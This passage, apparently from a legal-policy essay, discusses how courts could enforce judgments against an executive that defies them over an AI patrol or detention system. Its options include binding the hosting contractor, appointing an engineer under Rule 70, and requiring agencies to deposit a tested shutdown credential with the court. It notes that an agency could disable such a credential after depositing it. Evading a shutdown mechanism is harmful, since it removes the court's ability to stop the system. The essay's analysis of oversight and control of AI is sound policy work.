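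Just Security's *When the Executive Defies the Judiciary* suggests that courts could also disqualify government lawyers, rule against the government in the case itself, or appoint somebody else to enforce the order, though it warns that the last option could lead to an armed confrontation with federal officers. In *Constitutional Collision Course*, Perryman and Gilbert (2026) call for Congress to help judges deal with noncompliance. For example, Congress could move the marshals into the judicial branch, as a 2025 Senate bill proposed. The president would probably argue that enforcing judgments is executive work.

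The nearest software equivalent of a marshal is an engineer with access to the system. If a contractor hosts the patrol system, a judge may be able to order the contractor to suspend it, because an injunction can bind those who knowingly help a party to violate it. The contractor has reason to comply, since a court can reach its bank accounts and it has a reputation to protect. But the president's June 2026 memorandum on military AI aims to stop suppliers from switching off systems that troops use, and the more fully agencies carry it out, the less a court can achieve by ordering a supplier to suspend a system.

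Courts could also use Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 70, which lets them appoint someone else to perform a specific act if the government disobeys a final judgment requiring it. The act could be withdrawing a machine's authority to operate, but an engineer appointed by the court could not do this without the credentials. Congress could require agencies to deposit a working shutdown credential with the court before using a system to detain people inside the country. It would also have to require regular tests, because an agency could otherwise disable the credential after depositing it.
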